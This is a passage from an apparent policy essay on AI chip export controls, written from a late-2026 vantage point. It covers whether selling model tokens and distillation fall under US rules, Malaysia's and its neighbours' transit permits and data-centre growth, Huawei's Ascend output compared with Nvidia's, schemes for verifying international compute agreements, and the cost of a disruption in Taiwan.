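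The government could reply that distillation turns access into a release, because enough answers let a competitor copy the model's abilities. But the essay notes that under the rules, showing a foreigner the finished program that a computer runs is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory could justify blocking particular answers, but it would hardly justify blocking a whole model.

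A company sued over the letter on 23 June. The government lifted the restriction before any court ruled, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The episode shows that Washington can stop token sales within hours if the seller is American and chooses to comply, but it did not settle whether the law allows this.

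### Whether the remote-access rule covers tokens

Section 744.24, the November 2026 control on chips in foreign data centres, can be read to include or exclude token sales. It applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". Token buyers use computing power indirectly, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models. But the bureau's announcement describes the subject as remote access to chips and servers, which token buyers never control. The bureau's 2014 opinion that using a program in the cloud is not an export of the software also suggests that the section does not cover tokens.

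The narrower reading seems more likely, but the wider one would change little. The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, from which a seller can serve customers anywhere. For chips abroad, the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At DeepSeek's rate, that many chips would produce 70 billion output tokens a day. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 6 billion output tokens if each reply had 2,000 tokens. Even if Claude needs ten times as many chips per token as DeepSeek's models, producing those 6 billion tokens a day would take about 650 chips, which is below the limit.

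A control based on computing power works poorly against distillation, because distillation needs few tokens compared with an ordinary commercial service. BIS could still settle the wording after the comment period.

### China's draft controls

China's proposed export controls also treat a model differently from its output. The draft of 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer might need a licence to install such a model on servers in Singapore, but not to sell tokens to Singaporeans from servers in China.

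The exemption protects a growing export business and removes the need to check every user's nationality. It also leaves Chinese developers' models open to distillation by foreign competitors. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

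### Models that anyone can download

Sellers' restrictions all depend on customers having to come back for each answer. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control permanently. Users of an open-weight model need no account, the developer cannot see their prompts, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest closed ones, so a customer whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can still use AI that is capable but a few months behind. Distilling a closed model into an open one also spreads some of the closed model's abilities to people who never bought its tokens.

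Users of open-weight models still need chips. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which is more than eight H100s can hold, so a user would typically need two eight-chip servers. A small company or a smuggler could obtain those. Chip controls barely affect the use of smaller models, which run on gaming cards or laptops that mostly need no export licence.

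Serving the public takes much more hardware. The 1,814 H800s that DeepSeek used in February 2025 had a combined TPP of about 29 million, more than twice the limit in section 744.24. A Chinese company renting that many in Malaysia would need a US licence for the chips, even though the model is free. Agents require even more hardware, because an agent on a long task can use thousands of times as many tokens as a person asking one question.

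## Data centres and government rules in Southeast Asia

Many of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are in Malaysia, some of them a short drive from Singapore. The US needs customs officers, police and company registers in Malaysia and neighbouring countries to enforce its rules on those chips, but most of these countries' governments also want Chinese investment.

### Why data centres gathered around Singapore and Bangkok

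Singapore was the region's first large data-centre market. Many of the undersea cables that link East Asia with India and Europe land there, and banks and internet companies wanted servers nearby. But Singapore is a small island that generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas, and by 2020 data centres were using about 7% of that electricity. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019. In the first round after approvals resumed, in 2023, it awarded only about 80 megawatts, to Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese company GDS, and a partnership between Australia's AirTrunk and ByteDance.

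Much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor. Industrial land is far cheaper there, Malaysia's grid had generating capacity to spare, and the distance to Singapore delays signals by only a fraction of a millisecond. Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometres south of Singapore, is just as close but has a much smaller power grid. American cloud companies came to Bangkok partly to serve customers in Thailand, a country of about 66 million people. Thailand also has spare power capacity and large industrial estates on the coast southeast of the capital.

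ByteDance wants data centre capacity in Southeast Asia to keep servers near TikTok's hundreds of millions of users there, while Chinese AI developers wanted it to use Nvidia chips that they could not legally buy at home. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data centres' share of the investment Malaysia approved rose from 0.4% in 2021 to 43.9%, or RM95.8 billion (roughly $23 billion), in the first half of 2026.

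| Location | In operation | Planned | Large owners | Large customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | More than 1,400 MW (2024) | At least 300 MW under a 2024 plan, and up to 700 MW later on Jurong Island | Equinix, Digital Realty, ST Telemedia, Keppel, Google | American cloud companies, banks, ByteDance |
| Malaysia, with a large cluster in Johor | About 1,400 MW (2026) | Power contracts for about 5,900 MW (early 2025), including sites already running | Princeton Digital, Bridge, DayOne, YTL, AirTrunk | ByteDance, American cloud companies |
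| Batam | Tens of megawatts (2025) | About 220 MW at three sites | DayOne, Princeton Digital, a venture that includes Telkom Indonesia and Singtel | Few named publicly |
| Bangkok and the coast to its southeast | A few hundred megawatts (2025) | 300 MW at one Chinese-owned project alone | Amazon, Google, True IDC | American cloud companies, TikTok |

The planned figures are much less certain than the others, because developers reserve land and power for projects they may never build. Thailand mostly reports its plans in money rather than megawatts. bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026) puts the country's large data-centre projects at 750 billion baht, or about $23 billion. A building with its power and cooling costs around $10 million per megawatt, so that sum could pay for about 2,300 megawatts. If it also covers AI servers, which cost several times as much as the building,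 it might pay for only about 500 megawatts.

### How much of the capacity serves China

People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. This is hard to check because Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. Estimates for the region are also very uncertain. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of capacity linked to China at 32–63%.

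Megawatts are also a poor measure of how many AI chips a data centre holds. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 700 megawatts could power around 500,000 of them. The real number in Malaysia's China-facing data centres is probably much lower, since ordinary websites, storage and video use a lot of the space.

According to Teoh, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. At large data centres, this cap is far looser than the US limit on renting to Chinese companies, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s per data centre. The two limits are about equal at a site with 1,550 H100s. At a site with 10,000, a partner could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's rule, more than six times the US limit.

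### Five countries' rules on re-export and transit

A country that wants to stop diversion has to cover goods that merely pass through as well as goods its own companies export. In a transshipment, workers move the goods from one ship or plane to another. Goods in transit usually stay on board. Each of the five governments below starts from a different law:

| Country | National rule | US licence needed to bring in advanced chips? |
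|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A permit for exports, transshipments and transit of high-performance US AI chips, since July 2025 | Since November 2026 |
| Singapore | Permits for a list of strategic goods that largely follows international agreements | Since November 2026 |
| Thailand | A 2019 law on dual-use goods, written mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Since November 2026 |
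| Indonesia | No general law on strategic trade as of 2025, so officials rely on customs and criminal law | Since November 2026 |
| Vietnam | A decree of October 2025 on strategic trade, including re-exports and transit | Since 2023 |

American companies are exempt from the November 2026 requirement if they report their transactions.

Singapore has the most experienced customs service of the five. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He also promised "clear and firm" action against companies that use Singapore to get around them, and said US officials could carry out checks there, as they did at Megaspeed in June 2025.

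Sales figures exaggerate Singapore's role as a destination for chips. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 figures that Tham cites, but only 1% of the chips stayed there for use. Most never entered the country, because buyers ordered them through Singapore offices and had them delivered elsewhere. Investigators therefore need the delivery address rather than the invoice address.

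Police can act without a chip law, as a case in Indonesia shows. At the FBI's request, officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026. They found unused server racks with no GPUs in them, according to Ang, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. But such a raid comes long after the shipment, while a permit system gives officials a chance to ask questions beforehand.

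### Malaysia's permit, step by step

Malaysia's trade ministry, known as MITI, introduced its permit on 14 July 2025, with immediate effect. It works through the Strategic Trade Act of 2010:

1. The exporter works out whether the goods are high-performance AI chips of US origin. "Origin" is an awkward word here, because TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan and a customs officer would normally record where the goods were made. The permit makes sense only if "US origin" includes chips that American companies design.
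2. The exporter applies to the ministry for a Strategic Trade Permit before the chips leave. Someone who is only moving them through a Malaysian port or airport has to apply too.
3. Anyone who knows or suspects that the goods are meant for a restricted use must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The ministry relied on this catch-all clause because AI chips were not yet on Malaysia's list of strategic goods.
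4. Customs officers can stop a shipment that has no permit, and the exporter can face prosecution.

Before July 2025, a trader in Kuala Lumpur who sent Nvidia servers to China might have broken American law without breaking any Malaysian law. Malaysian officers can now investigate such a shipment under Malaysian law, without waiting for American authorities to act.

Malaysia's permit applies only when chips leave the country. Teoh notes that Malaysia requires no licence to import them. A sale between two Malaysian companies needs no permit, although it may now require an American licence. The permit also does not affect a Chinese company that rents the chips in Malaysia. A smuggler who labels AI servers as ordinary computers will not apply for a permit, so customs officers still have to find the shipment.

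Malaysian officials found 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026 that were moving between two other countries, the kind of traffic the permit was meant to catch. They have moved more slowly on companies operating inside Malaysia. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later the ministry denied that it had cleared the company. It said that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine, and that it was checking with customs whether any chips had been re-exported.

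### What followed the November rule

Lenders reacted before the rule came out. Banking executives told Teoh in the week of 10 November that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. The Megaspeed affair had already made new US controls likely. YTL Power, whose parent group is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to judge how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. One banker said no lender would finance a company once the United States started to investigate it.

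Nvidia then went further than the rule required. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) republished a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro passed this on to buyers. The rule requires licences but does not ban sales. Still, a supplier that faces heavy fines for a mistake has good reason to stop all shipments while its lawyers study the rule. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary, but even a short halt hurts a data centre that has borrowed to buy servers and has customers waiting.

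Malaysia has been the most active of the host governments. On 18 November Johari said that it was asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, and that it would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review past shipments under its own law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). The review covers both chips that came into the country and those that only passed through.

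On 1 December Johari asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia chips. He said Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). By then Washington had put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia had told the 117 projects not to host them, lease them capacity or do any other business with them.

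Johari's request is reasonable, but Malaysia is partly responsible for the problem. If it required an import licence, or made data centres declare their chips as a condition of approval, it would have its own list. The United States can help most with new shipments, since licence applications and American companies' reports will name the buyers. However, US law keeps licence applications confidential unless officials decide that disclosure is in the national interest. For chips that arrived before November 2026, Nvidia and the server makers have the best records.

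**Singapore** has concentrated on keeping its supply of chips. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reported that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke of preserving "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. She met the head of BIS on 17 November, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements. Tham's account gives no details of these, but a faster licensing route for known companies would be an obvious candidate.

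**Thailand's** officials have played down the effects. The Board of Investment, which recruits foreign investors, argued that the country was not affected because its main digital investors are American, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reported that the central bank also expected a limited impact, with some conditions. The vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, explained the rule more directly: "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods".

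The board's argument holds for Amazon and Google, which are exempt from licensing, but not for Thai operators, which need a licence. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that American cloud companies will gain an advantage over them. Companies that planned to rent to Chinese customers have a second problem, which Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) identifies as the country's main exposure. The research institute TDRI's approach is more useful than that of either optimistic agency because it sorts the projects into three risk groups, by how much they depend on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies.

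**Indonesia** said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect them.

### Investment from both powers

Before the November rule, Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* that Southeast Asian governments want data centres from both American and Chinese investors. He warned that they could lose access to US technology if they are careless about diversion, or Chinese capital if they follow Washington too closely. Mako advises them to tell both powers plainly what they will and will not do.

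On 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the country would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth RM233 billion, but would not accept conditions that stop China or anyone else from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. The two promises are compatible for now, because the US rules restrict who may use certain chips, and a Chinese company can still build an ordinary packaging plant in Penang.

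Chinese customers may provide half of Malaysia's data-centre business, but China invests little in the region's chip industry. *Between the superpowers*, a study by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds that China has supplied only 1.8% of foreign investment in new semiconductor projects in Southeast Asia since 2003. More than 90% came from the United States, Europe and the richer East Asian economies. The study cites estimates that the semiconductor industry accounts for a quarter of Malaysia's economy. If Malaysia had to choose, it would lose much more by damaging its chip industry than by turning away some data-centre tenants. China remains a large buyer of the region's chips, though its purchases fell by almost 22% between 2021 and 2024.

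Mako thinks the main obstacle to enforcement is a lack of capacity, more than a lack of political will. Chinese technology companies often own their foreign businesses through several layers of holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong, and each merger can change the structure. Data-centre operators in Johor seldom have current records of these ownership structures.

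A company can be hard to classify as Chinese or non-Chinese even when its ownership is public. DayOne, one of the larger data centre owners in Johor and Batam, was the international arm of China's GDS until new investors reduced GDS to a minority shareholder. Because DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore, it would probably not count as Chinese under the US headquarters test, but a regulator worried about Chinese influence might disagree. A regulator could not learn from either classification who rents DayOne's servers.

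Capacity is only part of the explanation. The Malaysian government could ask data centres for a list of tenants without expert investigators, but it has preferred not to, presumably because Chinese customers and their landlords value the privacy.

### Trade agreements and Pax Silica

Washington has also tried to get help through trade deals. Malaysia signed one in October 2025. The United States kept a 19% tariff on most Malaysian goods but exempted many products. In return, Malaysia agreed to cooperate on export controls and, in some cases, to adopt economic-security measures comparable to US ones. Thailand and Vietnam agreed to less detailed frameworks the same day, both of which mention cooperation on export controls.

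The Lowy Institute calls such terms coercive and says it is very uncertain how anyone will enforce them. The deals have also become less valuable to Southeast Asia because the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs they were meant to soften in early 2026. Those tariffs had exempted semiconductors anyway, and chip licences now matter more than tariffs to data-centre owners in Johor. Governments still have a reason to maintain good relations with Washington, which has since opened new trade investigations that could lead to other tariffs.

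Pax Silica is a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals to computing power, that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Singapore was a founding signatory, but Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam were not. Under the partnership's declaration, which is not legally binding, members should protect sensitive technology from countries of concern and rely less on suppliers that could exploit their dependence. The declaration also offers joint projects, investment and closer ties with other members' companies. Around the time of the partnership's Washington summit in June 2026, American businesses met officials from the Philippines, Singapore and New Zealand to discuss a regional supply chain for AI hardware, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Strengthening a Trilateral AI Supply Chain Across Southeast Asia* (2026).

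The November rule imposed the same licence requirement on Singapore, a member of the partnership, as on Malaysia and Indonesia, which had not signed at the start. This makes it harder to persuade Singapore's neighbours to join. The simplest way for the US to change their minds would be to offer quicker licences to members that let US officials inspect data centres, as Singapore already does.

### Joint customs work and a regional register

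A country that tightens its rules alone may only shift the trade to a neighbouring country. The Lowy Institute describes "incentive shopping", in which chip companies approach several governments to see which will offer the most support. Server dealers could shop for lax rules in the same way. Mako therefore recommends that the region coordinate its export controls, which would also make it harder for outside powers to play governments off against each other.

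The cheapest first step is to use records that customs services already have. Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) exchange some trade documents electronically. They could add the serial numbers of AI servers to these documents and match departures with arrivals. Suppose a Malaysian company exports 100 servers to Thailand, and Thai customs have recorded no arrival after 30 days. Today both countries' customs services might miss this, but with matched records they would know which exporter to call.

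A register of chips would go further, and Johari's ministry wants a public one to track shipments, according to The News International. Malaysia should be able to maintain it, since 117 projects there cover most of the places large numbers of chips could legally go. The register would not reveal remote use unless operators also reported their large tenants. Publishing it in full would show thieves and competitors where the most valuable servers are, so opening it only to officials seems wiser.

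The hardest question is who else may read the register. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would want access, and might approve licences faster in return. Chinese investors would object to having their details sent to Washington. Governments could keep the register in the region and answer American requests one case at a time, as police forces do. This would be slower and make it harder for BIS to spot patterns across countries, but it may be the most that a government courting both the United States and China would agree to.

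## What the controls have achieved, and whether concentration helps or harms

At the end of 2025, Chinese developers could use roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and foreign rentals. Google alone owned about 5 million. American companies have more money to spend on chips, so part of this gap would exist even without export controls. The size of that part depends on what China can make for itself and what it would have bought without the controls.

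### China's own AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects Nvidia to make about 5.9 million chips, most of them several times as fast as Huawei's. Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

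Epoch AI builds its estimate from Huawei's memory supply. The last column multiplies the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100:

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
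| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14% of Huawei's output. The 950PR's slower memory is adequate for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but poor for generating the reply. The 910C is using up the rest of the about 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 control. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

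Even the supply of Chinese HBM is uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it ships. Epoch AI assumes that most of it comes from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Shortages are already affecting buyers. In September the Russian technology site CNews reported that Chinese companies had raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50% in two months because of memory costs.

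Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit operations. The 950DT compares better on memory speed. If it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, so the 950DT is a better buy for generating tokens than its arithmetic speed suggests.

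SMIC, which makes the processor dies, has enough factory capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. But SMIC struggles to get working dies from those wafers. Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950, probably for this reason. If 70% of SMIC's phone processors, at 137 square millimetres, had no defects, the simple defect model predicts that 18% of the larger Ascend dies and 35% of the smaller ones would have none. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into a finished Ascend takes eight months, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC.

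China's total AI chip output also includes chips from Huawei's rivals. According to Tom's Hardware, Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but it needs wafers from the same foundry as Huawei and is also short of HBM.

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12–18 million, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

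### Compute shortages and the gap between models

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company trained it with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the top American developers within three to five years below 20%.

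DeepSeek's choices support the complaint that chips are to blame for weak models, though developers have an obvious reason to make it. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Chinese models are six to eight months behind US models, according to the best measurements. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the June 2026 model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In April, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

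Test scores can make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, and Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in ETNews that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on a widely used index in October. But many public tests no longer separate the best models, and developers can train on similar questions. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, the scores were 42% and 78%. The private test may be harder, but a gap on harder problems still matters because buyers also want AI for hard work.

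It is hard to tell how much of this performance China owes to its own chips. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire notes that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. If he is right, the gap is small more because of failures in the controls than because of Chinese self-sufficiency.

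### What China might have bought

A rough calculation can indicate how much computing power Chinese buyers would get without the controls. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other places affected by the new rules had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers took 20% of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Huawei is making. That is about 1.2 million chips, which would cost $47 billion at $40,000 each. This total is not unreasonable, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion in 2025.

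The estimate is probably still too high. Chinese companies might not have found that much money, and American spending has grown so fast that China's share would have fallen anyway. But the calculation leaves out the chips that Huawei could have ordered from TSMC. Even if the true figure were half the estimate, China would have obtained far more computing power than it can make.

Beijing's own limits complicate the comparison. They explain little before the summer of 2025, because Chinese companies were buying every chip they legally could until then. Washington banned H20 sales that April and later reversed the ban, but sales stayed low mainly because Beijing discouraged buyers. Both governments restricted the H200 in 2026. Only Washington has stopped sales of Blackwell chips, the ones Chinese developers most want, though Beijing might restrict those too if Washington allowed them.

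The H20 ban strengthened Beijing's case for buying from Huawei by showing Chinese buyers that their supply could end suddenly. Some of the sales that China blocked were therefore lost indirectly because of US rules.

### Did the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

The evidence that controls slowed Chinese chipmaking is strong. Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses. The HBM control limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Huawei plans to compensate for the lower transistor density by stacking processor dies, but Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip built this way before 2030, two years after Nvidia's first. Chinese developers have had to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or wait. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported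 in late November that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, partly because of export controls.

Critics of the controls can point to how fast China is building replacements. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero", though he presumably means advanced AI chips, since Nvidia still sells less powerful products there. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. CXMT would have had much less reason to expand if its customers could still buy HBM from Samsung. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says Huawei has brought its next major chip forward by nine months.

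Software may matter more in the long run. Nvidia's CUDA improved because the best developers used it and reported its faults. The controls now push some of China's best developers onto Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which could improve in the same way and then compete with Nvidia in other countries.

But the growth in Huawei's production overstates how much China has replaced foreign supply. The Decoder cites SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, largely by using up a stock of 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made. China also wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up its first large national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018. Nvidia can sell nearly everything TSMC makes for it, so the controls have lost it future customers more than present revenue. American toolmakers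 have lost more because they have fewer other buyers waiting.

The controls have clearly reduced China's computing power and have probably kept its models somewhat further behind than they would have been. They have probably also sped up substitution, but so far the substitutes replace only a small part of what China lost.

Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone in 2027, so its output that year should help show whether Chinese memory makers can replace it. If production falls, Huawei was depending on the stockpile. If it keeps rising without large-scale smuggling, Chinese memory makers have caught up faster than Epoch AI expects. Someone would have to take Ascend chips apart to find out whose memory is inside.

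A second test would compare tools the United States controls with similar ones it doesn't. Most machines for stacking and bonding dies are uncontrolled, and Chinese companies are buying many of them from the Dutch company Besi. If Chinese toolmakers gain market share faster where imports are restricted, the controls are speeding up the replacement of foreign tools with Chinese ones. For AI models, researchers would need to know which chips trained each model and how much of its training data came from American models, and Chinese developers have little reason to disclose either.

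### Counting chips for an international agreement

Some researchers value the narrow supply chain for a reason unrelated to competition with China. If governments ever agree to limit the most dangerous AI development, each will want proof that the others are complying, and advanced chips are easier to count while few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and could share one training run among them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry, a record of everyone who handles each chip, and limits on production. Together, the proposals would work roughly like this:

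1. Foundries declare how many wafers they process and how many good dies they get. Memory makers declare the HBM stacks they ship, and packaging plants declare finished units and scrap.
2. Inspectors check the declarations against each other. A thousand wafers with 28 good dies each yield 28,000 dies, enough for 14,000 two-die accelerators, which need 112,000 HBM stacks. If memory makers shipped 120,000, the extra 8,000 could be scrap or could be in 1,000 undeclared accelerators, so inspectors ask to see the scrap.
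3. Each finished chip goes into the registry under its serial number, and every company that handles it reports the transfer.
4. Inspectors count the chips when they reach a data centre, and use cameras and later visits to confirm that they stay there.
5. The data centre accounts for what its chips compute. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>25</sup>, the owner has to explain at least two-thirds of the chips' time.

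The second step depends most on concentration. A dishonest foundry could understate its yield and keep the extra dies, but it would also need a memory maker and a packaging plant to falsify their records. With three HBM makers and one dominant packaging company, such a scheme would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments could also halt production at these few sites if an agreement broke down.

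Counting new chips does not locate those already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI, using public sources, could match only about 15% of the world's AI computing power to particular large data centres, and that hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips have no known owner. Better algorithms also make the search harder, because smaller sites can then reach the same capability. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years.

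The last step is also the least developed. Scher and Thiergart think most of the technical methods need years of research, though inspectors with enough access could do much of the work without them. They also assume strong political support for an agreement, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that governments have yet to build that consensus. The location of the factories is a diplomatic problem too, because most are in Taiwan, which China claims and most countries do not recognise as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has set a precedent, however, by inspecting nuclear sites in Taiwan even though Taiwan is not a member.

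### What a disruption in Taiwan would cost

The same concentration means that one disaster could stop most of the world's AI chip production. Earthquakes are the most frequent danger, and so far TSMC has coped well. It estimated that the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024 cost it about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) and that a smaller one near its Tainan factories in January 2025 cost it NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million). Most production resumed within days.

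A blockade would be far worse. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel. Natural gas generates more than 40% of its electricity, and its gas reserves would last less than two weeks at normal use. The government could ration power to favour chip factories, but the factories also need imported chemicals, gases and spare parts. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce world economic output by about 5% in the first year and a war by about 10%, or $10 trillion. These figures cover all industries and depend heavily on assumptions about sanctions and which countries would fight.

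For AI alone, a blockade of Taiwan would mainly slow the growth of computing power, because chips already in data centres would keep working. At Nvidia's 2026 rate of production, a three-month halt would mean about 5.8 million fewer H100-equivalents, equal to more than a quarter of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The shortage would last much longer than the blockade, since a restarted factory would need about four months to turn new wafers into finished chips. Factories in Arizona could not fill the gap while their dies still go to Taiwan for packaging.

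### Power, resilience and the number of sites

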